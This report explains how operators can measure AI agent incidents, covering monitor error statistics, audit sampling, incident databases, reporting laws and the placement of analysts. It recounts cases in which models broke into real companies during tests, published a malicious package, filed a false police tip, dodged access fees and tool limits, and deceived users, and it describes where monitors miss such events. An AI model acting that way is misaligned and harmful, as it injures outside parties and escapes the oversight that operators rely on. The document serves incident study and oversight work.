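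The monitor also interrupts the work of legitimate users. Measuring only this disruption would favour switching the monitor off, but leaving it out is just as misleading. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read a model's internal activity, acknowledges that it did not measure the burden of intervening and so could not estimate the monitors' net value.

The invented company can compare the harm averted with the burden on users by measuring both in hours. Suppose each of the 800 false alarms takes up 15 minutes of a user's time and each of the 1,000 reviews takes 10 minutes, for a total of about 370 hours. If the monitor stops 100 incidents in time and each would have taken five hours to repair, it saves 500 hours and is worth having. If each would have taken two hours, it saves only 200 and is not worth having, unless some of those incidents would have been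 far worse than the average. The company should therefore judge the monitor by both harm averted and burden on users, and use the counts of flags and confirmed incidents to calculate them.

### Auditing the sessions that the monitor did not flag

None of these figures measures how many incidents the monitor missed. To find out, the company has to read some of the sessions the monitor did not flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged ones to estimate misses.

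Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find 2 incidents. If the other unflagged sessions contain incidents at a similar rate, the monitor missed about 400 incidents in total (2 / 10,000 × 1,999,000 unflagged sessions).

| | Sessions | Incidents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | Reviewers read every session |
| Not flagged | 1,999,000 | about 400 | 2 found in a random 10,000 |
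| Total | 2,000,000 | about 600 | |

On this estimate the agent causes 300 incidents per million sessions, and the monitor catches a third of them.

But the estimate of 400 rests on two sessions, and by chance the company could easily have found one or five instead. Counts of rare, independent events can be described with the Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% range of 0.24 to 7.2 for the true average when the observed count is 2. Scaled up to all unflagged sessions, that is about 50 to 1,440 missed incidents. The total is then between 250 and 1,640, and the monitor catches between 12% and 80% of them. The company can conclude that the monitor misses incidents, probably more than 50, but it still doesn't know whether the monitor catches most of them.

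A larger audit narrows these ranges, but slowly. If reviewers read 40,000 sessions and find 8 incidents, the estimate is still 400, but its range narrows to between 170 and 790, and the range for the monitor's share narrows to between 20% and 54%. At five minutes a session, the reading would take over 3,300 hours. A second AI system could do much of it more cheaply, but it would also miss some incidents, so someone would have to audit it too.

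Researchers who use language models as judges have a standard correction for such errors, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let θ be the true share of sessions with an incident. A monitor's flags come partly from real incidents and partly from harmless sessions:

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + false alarm rate × (1 − θ)

Here sensitivity is the share of incidents that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Solving for θ gives

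θ = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 0.05%, the false alarm rate is 0.04% and the sensitivity is 33.3%. The formula gives 0.03%, or 300 per million, as it should. (The tiny false alarm rate is compatible with four flags in five being false, because harmless sessions are so much more common than incidents.)

The formula is unreliable when incidents are rare. If the false alarm rate were 0.045%, the estimate would drop to 150 per million. A company would have to know the false alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, so it is better to have people check the flags. The correction is more useful for common events. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police records, reports that a language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 incident logs.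 A similar adjustment, based on human review, lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a range of 3.7% to 6.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judging model's error rates, and a way to divide human checking so that the interval is as narrow as possible.

No correction can help if the monitor flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the agent's automated quality gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and most of these notes concerned the contents of the cart or the customer's confirmation of the order. The judge could score a conversation only on intent,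 brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all of those notes under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate anyway, because its designers had set it to fail a conversation only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. An audit can show that a monitor is missing incidents, but in this case the researchers had to inspect how the monitor worked to explain why.

### Comparing two months

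If use of the invented agent doubles to 4,000,000 sessions while incidents rise from 600 to 900, the rate falls from 300 to 225 incidents per million sessions. Both the rate and the count matter. The rate measures how safe the agent is to use, which has improved, and the count measures the total harm it does, which has risen by 50%.

However, the company would not know the totals exactly. Suppose reviewers confirm 300 incidents in the second month, and an audit of 20,000 unflagged sessions finds 3 more. The 95% range for the rate is then about 105 to 515 per million, compared with 125 to 820 for the first month. From those figures alone, the company could not tell whether the rate had fallen, risen or stayed the same.

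The same problem appears in real evaluations. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two versions of an interactive test. An automatic scorer measured a difference of 11 percentage points, which fell to 3 after correction for the scorer's errors. Including the uncertainty in those errors gave a range of −15 to +20 points, so the paper concluded that the result could not support a headline claim.

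It is better to compare months by confirmed incidents per million sessions. The company then doesn't need to know what share of incidents the monitor catches, provided that share is the same in both months. Confirmed incidents fell from 100 per million sessions to 75, and the counts of 200 and 300 are large enough to put the fall between 10% and 37%. But if the monitor's share dropped from 33% to 25%, the true rate did not fall.

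### Seeded cases

To check whether detection has changed, analysts can plant records of known incidents in the stream that the monitor reads, without telling the reviewers which ones are planted, and count how many the monitor and reviewers catch. If confirmed incidents fall by half while the share of planted cases caught stays the same, incidents have probably become rarer. If that share also falls by half, the monitoring has got worse.

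Anthropic ran a small test of its monitoring by inserting five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. The second stage, which filters the first stage's flags, surfaced four of the five transcripts. That is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true share of such transcripts it would surface could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The company also acknowledged that it regularly updated this stage's filters without measuring how many real cases the new filters would discard.

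The invented company would need to plant about 470 cases each month to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 33% to 25%. This is still less work than reading tens of thousands of ordinary sessions, because software can insert the cases and reviewers read only those that get through.

Planted cases measure how well the monitor detects incidents like the planted ones. In Anthropic's tests, one monitor flagged 96% of one set of artificial cases and 72% of another, so the choice of cases can change the result a good deal. Records of past incidents are more realistic, but they only cover incidents that somebody noticed, which are easier to detect than average. A sensible set would include some incidents that the monitor missed and an audit found, and dull accidents as well as dramatic ones.

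Analysts then need to remove the planted test cases from the count. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts in five months of OpenAI monitoring its internal coding agents, and that many came from deliberate tests. Nobody can calculate a rate from that figure without knowing how many were tests.

Reports from staff can serve as a second detector. Suppose the invented company's engineers report 60 incidents, and 20 of these are among the 200 that the monitor caught. The monitor then caught a third of the engineers' cases. If it caught a third of all incidents, the total is again 200 × 60 / 20 = 600. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two detectors work independently, which is doubtful here because a blatant incident is easy for both to detect. SecurityBrief New Zealand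 also reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. With that overlap, the method would estimate that the monitor misses nothing, but the result is equally consistent with employees noticing only the obvious cases.

Staff and customers still find many incidents that monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

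### What a clean audit shows

If the audit of 10,000 unflagged sessions had found no incidents, the monitor could still have missed about 600 among the company's two million sessions. This figure comes from the rule of three. If a share p of the sessions contain an incident, the chance that n random sessions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Analysts therefore take 3/n as the 95% upper limit on p. For 10,000 sessions the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 600 in two million.

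Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to their ordering agent. The gate caught none of 23 defects, so they put the upper limit on its catch rate at 3/23, or 13%.

The limit is useless when the harm that matters is much rarer than the audit can detect. If one session in a million ends in disaster, an audit of 10,000 sessions will find no disasters 99% of the time, so a clean result is likely even from a dangerous system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a theorem. For any cap on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, and varying the prompts does not help. The harm rate depends on what the scorer counts as harm, so a stricter scorer that also counts borderline cases can make a problem detectable again. Such rare events matter at the current scale of use. *Rare Event Estimation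 via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even one-in-a-billion failures will be numerous.

Researchers can learn more from a test that finds no failures if they measure something finer than pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given bad behaviour, even when that probability was tiny. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added queries, so they could extend the trend to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones.

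The rule of three similarly assumes that the sessions are a random sample of the use in question, that they are independent of one another, and that the reviewers recognise an incident when they see one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits of this kind for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that the audits do not test the assumptions behind the limits.

An audit also covers only recorded sessions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee whose use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff discovered this from the damage, and no sample of the company's logs would have included it.

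### Rare and severe events

A random audit is inefficient when the worst incidents occur in a small part of the work. Suppose 100,000 of the invented company's sessions give the agent permission to change live customer data. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would include only about 500 of these. In stratified sampling, analysts divide the sessions into groups and sample the dangerous group more heavily, so they might read 5,000 sessions with the permission and 5,000 without it.

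If they find 5 incidents in the first group and 1 in the second, they must weight each result by the size of its group:

5 / 5,000 × 100,000 + 1 / 5,000 × 1,900,000 = 100 + 380 = 480

Someone who ignored the weights would scale up 6 incidents in 10,000 sessions to an estimate of 1,200. The sample gives a fairly good estimate for the dangerous group, with a range of about 30 to 230, but a very poor one for the other group, with a range of 10 to 2,100. That trade-off is reasonable if incidents in the other group are mostly trivial.

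Anthropic sampled its internal traffic on this principle. One monitor read 25% of the exchanges in which common coding agents took actions, 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. Each incident found at the 25% rate represents about 4 incidents in the traffic, and each one found at 0.2% represents about 500. If the monitor finds nothing at 0.2%, there could still be up to about 1,500 incidents, which is the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. These figures apply to single exchanges, and a long session has many. If an agent takes ten actions in a session, sampling a quarter of actions gives a 94% chance of reading at least one, but the sample may still miss the action that caused the damage.

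The division into groups may also be wrong, because analysts base it on where they already believe the danger lies. Test designers have met this problem in a related method. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates test questions where a model tends to fail, then reweights the results to estimate the true failure rate. It keeps some questions from the original mix so that no single result can receive a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that if the concentrated sample neglects part of the region where failures occur, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse. An operator should likewise keep part of every audit fully random.

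Even a perfect count of incidents gives a misplaced file the same weight as a destroyed database. The usual remedy is to weight each kind of incident by its severity and add up the results, as the British did when they measured damage to cruisers in months out of service. Morse and Kimball referred to "the vexing question of comparative values", and that question is no easier for AI, where harms include lost work, leaked data and injury.

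The choice of weights can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one month has 590 minor incidents, 9 moderate and 1 severe, and the next has 500, 5 and 2. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the total falls from 780 to 750, a slight improvement. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, it rises from 11,490 to 21,000. The second set may be closer to what people care about, but the whole rise comes from one extra severe incident, which could easily be chance. The company should fix its weights before it sees the data, and report severe incidents separately as well as in the total.

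People also disagree about what severity means. It can mean how much harm an incident did, how close it came to doing harm, or how urgently it needs a response. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the European Union's AI Act allows 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The deadline for disruptions is presumably shortest because they need a faster response, not because they are worse than deaths, so an analyst who used the deadlines to rank incidents by harm would get the order wrong.

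Weighting flags by severity can keep some incidents from reaching reviewers. Anthropic found that its monitor had flagged two cases in which a model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a reviewer through the monitoring system, probably because the second stage favoured behaviour that might lead to a catastrophe. The company would have liked to see these cases because the model had clearly gone against what its users wanted. An operator that ranks flags by severity can guard against this by also sending reviewers a small random sample of the low-ranked ones.

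## What field data on AI incidents exist, and what have they shown?

The companies that run AI systems have the fullest records of what goes wrong, because they can store every conversation and every action an agent takes. Everyone else depends on what those companies publish, what users post online and what journalists report. Each of these sources leaves out some incidents, and the ones that remain are seldom typical.

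### Conversations in which the user becomes unhappy

OpenAI can search its stored ChatGPT conversations for failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar problems. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

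Some of the failures were serious for the user. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing everything. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it could not do. Other failures were only irritating. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same question, a fault that a tester could not have noticed by reading any one of the messages alone.

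Having judges examine only the conversations in which the mood worsens is a good way to discover new kinds of failure, but it doesn't work well for counting them. Suppose that the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judges would examine 5,000 and could find 100 violations. The other 95,000 would contain 950 more, so the search would miss about nine tenths of the violations even if the judges made no mistakes.

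The doubling may also be partly because judges find more violations when unhappy users point them out. In the spreadsheet case, Sheahan notes that the error would have been hard to spot if the user had not explained what happened. The same code could look harmless in a conversation that ended before the user ran it.

Some harms are unlikely to appear. A user who likes being flattered may be happy with bad advice, and anyone the user deceives with ChatGPT's help isn't in the conversation to complain. In one case ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judges noticed it only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The search also left out users whose settings don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

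The judges are improving. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than two older OpenAI models at finding real problems and avoiding false alarms. But bad behaviour was more common in that set than it is in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the judges' findings in real use will be false alarms.

### What aggregation protects and what it hides

Conversation logs contain medical questions, business secrets and family quarrels, so companies have good reason to limit who reads them. One solution is to show analysts only descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024 and has since used it in reports on what people do with Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards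 groups that are too small, so analysts see common topics and their frequency without reading anybody's conversation.

The minimum group size protects privacy, because a group of one would describe one person. But it also hides rare events, and many incidents are rare. In the first invented example, a coding agent made 12 unauthorised deletions in 40,000 sessions. If the system discarded every group smaller than 50, those deletions could not form their own group and would probably end up in a large one with a title such as "repairing failing tests".

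Aggregation also removes details that an analyst needs to explain an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists what investigators need from the logs, including the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions. A summary such as "deleted some files while fixing a test" omits nearly all of this. The paper also warns that attackers may still be able to identify people in the data despite pseudonyms and aggregation.

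Aggregates are much better for measuring exposure. An operator could use them to estimate how many sessions involve deleting files, and whether that number is growing, without anyone reading private material. Analysts would then need full transcripts only for the few sessions where something seems to have gone wrong.

### Anthropic's searches of old test runs

In July 2026, Anthropic found three incidents in its cybersecurity tests, where there were no customers to report problems. They occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude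 could have reached the internet. Staff identified the three incidents, spread over six runs, within a day of starting.

In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

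None of the three organisations had noticed. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone knew an AI model had written it. An outside database of AI incidents therefore could not have included any of these events until Anthropic searched its logs and published the results.

The July search was incomplete. Anthropic explained in a September follow-up that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, three months before the earliest incident in the July report. The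 search had left out this transcript, so more careful reading of the transcripts it covered would not have caught the incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

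The large scan provides much better evidence than the July search, but finding the four known incidents is only a weak test of it. A method that catches half of all such incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen, and the scan's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. The company also found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The large scan did catch this incident, but a model that reads transcripts could make the same mistake on others.

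Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in interpreting the evidence, and that its own claims about Claude's beliefs had been too strong. An analyst who sorted incidents by cause in August would have had to reclassify these in September.

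In late August, Anthropic also reported running monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems, it found no case of a model breaking out, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. These near misses are useful because a misconfiguration had also caused the earlier incidents.

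### Two counts with different denominators

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a similar exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In nine of the institute's 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 36%), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

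Anthropic's July search found six such runs in 141,006, or about 43 per million, roughly 5,000 times lower than the institute's rate. The two rates can't be compared directly as measures of danger, because the models had very different exposure to the internet. The institute had deliberately given one model internet access during one exercise, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's total covers several models and many tests, most of them run without an internet connection. A fairer comparison would count only runs with an open connection.

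The testers had switched off the safeguards that released models normally have and had told the model to attack something, so neither figure estimates what happens to customers. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes incidents that were milder and closer to everyday work. It sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

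One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the incident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to write that it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

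According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them about it. They then found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached them, so no investigator spent time on it. Whether it counts as an incident or a near miss depends on whether false information in a murder case is harmful in itself. The police evidently thought it was, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

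Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, dates the discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the event. The police learned of it nine or ten days later, on 7 October by most accounts and on 8 October by Anthropic's. Faster detection could have shortened the delay by more than two months, compared with about a week for faster reporting.

The October findings came from the review that began in July, according to Dmytro Syzov's report (2026) for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The first search could not have found the police tip because it covered only cybersecurity tests. The September scan was far broader, but it looked for signs of internet access and for incidents about as severe as the four already known. Web addresses are expected in the transcript of a model whose job is to visit web pages, and Anthropic rates the October cases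 as much less severe than the break-ins. The September result could therefore be correct and still leave out a false tip to the police.

Later searches found the fourth break-in, which the July search had missed because it did not include the transcripts, and the police tip, which it had missed because Anthropic was looking for something else. An operator can reduce the first problem by keeping a complete list of where its models run and where it stores the records. The second is harder to reduce, since a search for known kinds of failure will not find unknown ones. Reading a random sample helps find common failures, and searching for unhappy users helps where there are users, but when an agent works alone on a website, there is nobody to be unhappy until the owner reads the logs.

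### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases from several companies in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 while testing models that companies had shared with it, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from companies.

The catalogue scores each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers those that resisted people who were investigating them or trying to shut them down. Operators can therefore compare the scores with the oversight they already have in place.

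Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

That inference is sound for these 44 incidents, but they are a poor guide to what agents do in general. An agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue, because somebody has to find an incident before METR can list it. METR warns that companies may not have caught or reported much more severe incidents.

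The selection affects the other figures too. METR determined that more than 100 solutions in its own tests involved cheating, and included the ones it found most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This split mainly reflects how much each company had published in a form METR could use, rather than how often its models misbehave. There is also some reason to doubt the finer scores, since METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each tier, and seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself.

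### Transcripts that users post online

Some users post evidence of AI failures that companies never publish. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,420 transcripts from X (formerly Twitter) and counted 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users want.

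The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI along with words related to scheming, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared conversation. Software screened the posts, scored them for evidence and merged reports of the same event. A case had to score at least 5 out of 9 to count as an incident. A shared link is good evidence because the user cannot alter the conversation behind it. A screenshot is easier to fake, but it can show an agent working outside a chatbot.

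The total of 698 includes behaviour that the researchers call "scheming-related", such as openly ignoring an instruction, so it is not a count of schemes. Agents disregarded direct instructions, got round safeguards and lied to users, sometimes causing real losses such as deleted files, but the researchers found no catastrophe. The study's most useful result is that several behaviours previously reported only in experiments also occur in ordinary use, since one well-documented case of a behaviour is enough to establish that it does.

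The growth in incidents is harder to interpret. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion would explain some of the increase, but a factor of about 2.9 would remain. That remainder could come from heavier use, which the number of posts doesn't measure, or from users becoming more willing to post screenshots when an agent frustrated them.

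The method captures a failure only if a user notices it, thinks it is worth sharing, is free to share it and uses X. Employees who work with confidential code are often not free to share what they see. The method also works worst on scheming, the behaviour it was designed to detect, because users don't notice a fully successful scheme and so can't post about it.

### Databases built from the news

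The AI Incident Database collects cases from the press and reports from the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of harm. Both cover many companies and kinds of AI, including systems whose operators would not publish anything themselves.

AI incident databases don't all count the same things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's definition requires that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database also hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, to allow for disagreement about them, but nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database. A researcher comparing causes across all its cases would first have to reclassify many of them.

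Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that reliance on news favours incidents that are novel, emotional or involve a death. News coverage is therefore less likely to capture an incident such as an agent quietly deleting the wrong folder. Reports can also take days or months to enter a database, so they are of little use in an emergency.

Two entries in the OECD monitor show how hard it is to count incidents from news stories. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the study of posts on X, so a single entry contains nearly 700 cases. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing* (2026) combines the break-ins at three organisations. Anyone counting entries would give a study of hundreds of events less weight than two separate stories about a single chatbot.

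The second entry also shows that a database can preserve an explanation that was later revised. It is dated 1 September and attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, which was Anthropic's main explanation at the time. Eight days later, the company published its revised view that the models' own reasoning was also at fault. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so an analyst should treat an entry as a pointer to the original reports.

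Such databases are still useful for finding types of harm that an operator has not considered, and harms that the victim knows about and the company does not. But they depend partly on companies searching their own records and disclosing what they find. The police tip became news only because Anthropic found and disclosed it. If another company never searched its logs, its agents could do the same thing every week without appearing in any database.

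### What the reporting laws add

Laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report incidents they would prefer not to disclose. Three of the main laws compare as follows.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
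| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters), or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours |

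California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Article 73, which covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, was due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

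*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set an even higher threshold, tying safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's definition, so companies have one definition to apply in both states.

These laws would have added very little to the data described so far. None of the events in Anthropic's reviews seems to meet the Californian definition, because nobody died or was injured, and the company found no attempt to evade its controls by deceiving it. The false tip probably does not meet the European definition either. Breaking into a company's database might count as serious harm to property, but it happened during a test, and a test model is not obviously a high-risk system in use. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz, a former US official, who described the October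 report as voluntary and used it to argue for independent verification.

The deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic told the police about the tip within about nine days of finding it, which would have met a 15-day deadline even though the event was almost three months old by then. A company that does not search its logs breaks no deadline, because it has found nothing to report. To shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery, a law would have to require monitoring, or at least regular searches of stored records.

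Reports to a regulator do not automatically reach analysts either. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of incidents, but in anonymised and aggregated form. This protects companies and victims but removes the details that would help another operator avoid the same failure. The reporting threshold is also so high that there may be too few incidents for the aggregate to be informative.

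### Near misses and voluntary reports

Aviation gets much of its information from events that hurt nobody. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who notice something unsafe. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This gives people a reason to report errors that nobody else would have noticed.

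No widely used equivalent exists for AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Article 73 does not cover near misses. California's clause on deceptive models comes closest because it can apply before any harm occurs, but only when the danger is catastrophic. The paper also describes a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reporting that would treat near misses as incidents.

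The case for such a scheme is strong, because one company's report of a failure can lead another to find its own. Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. If a company had reported the first harmless case of a test that was supposed to be sealed but had an open internet connection, others could have checked their tests before any model broke into anything.

Copying the aviation reporting system for AI would leave several difficulties. A pilot knows when two aircraft came too close, but an AI agent may try something dangerous while nobody is watching, so many reports would have to come from logs instead of witnesses. AI companies also stay silent less because they fear punishment for one employee than because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity and helping attackers. Removing names may not be enough when only a few companies could have had a particular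 incident. Nor would the reports show how often incidents happen, a limitation NASA warns about in its own system.

For now, most of what outsiders learn comes from companies that choose to publish. Fortune notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models. That month, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

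The criteria for including incidents matter more than the number of reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used Claude for cyberattacks, fraud and other harmful purposes between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that the cases are the most notable and novel, not typical. Only one involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Those models may be safer, or criminals may have used them less or hidden their activity better, and selected cases cannot show which explanation is correct. If a company published every incident above a fixed severity, along with the number of sessions it had searched, outsiders could begin to calculate rates.

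## Where should the analysts sit, and what access do they need?

An analyst of AI incidents has to read the records in full, question the people involved and take the results to someone who can change how the system runs. In the wartime services, this meant working across lines of command. Morse and Kimball thought it was a waste of talent to form an operational research group before the scientists and officers had agreed on how it would work across those lines.

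### The wartime rules

The analysts belonged to the command that did the fighting, not to a laboratory or a supply branch, because they had to compare weapons impartially. Morse and Kimball feared that an analyst placed elsewhere would become a "salesman for a laboratory". For example, an analyst working for the designers of the electric torpedo would have found it awkward to report that the older torpedo sank more merchant ships.

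In an AI company, analysts would similarly report to whoever sets the coding agent's permissions and runs its monitors, rather than to the team that trained the model. Analysts on the training team might be slow to conclude that the model is unreliable. They might also try to fix a problem in the next model when changing the agent's permissions would be enough.

The analysts also saw highly secret information but could not give orders. Armed forces normally match authority to knowledge, so that a soldier knows just enough to do his job and a general knows nearly everything. Morse and Kimball's reason for separating the two was that people who must make a decision find it hard to look at an operation impersonally. Scientists who became executives lost much of their value as analysts, although some made excellent executives. Even a temporary military rank could make it harder for analysts to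 approach junior staff as equals. A programmer whose AI agent has just deleted a folder may likewise speak more freely to somebody who has no say over her pay.

The US Navy's analysts needed direct contact with several levels of the organisation. Orders travelled down a single chain of command so that nobody received conflicting ones, but the chain was a poor way to send urgent technical information because most officers along it had little technical training. Busy officers also could not be expected to work out which questions the analysts should study. The Navy therefore kept its main group of analysts at fleet headquarters and placed smaller groups with commands in the field. The groups exchanged facts directly, but orders still went through the chain, and formal reports needed the approval of the command concerned.

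Analysts rotated between headquarters and the field about every six months. Those who stayed at headquarters lost touch with operations, and those in the field learned things they could not have learned from documents. Field commands often objected to losing a good analyst, but Morse and Kimball thought rotation was worth the annoyance.

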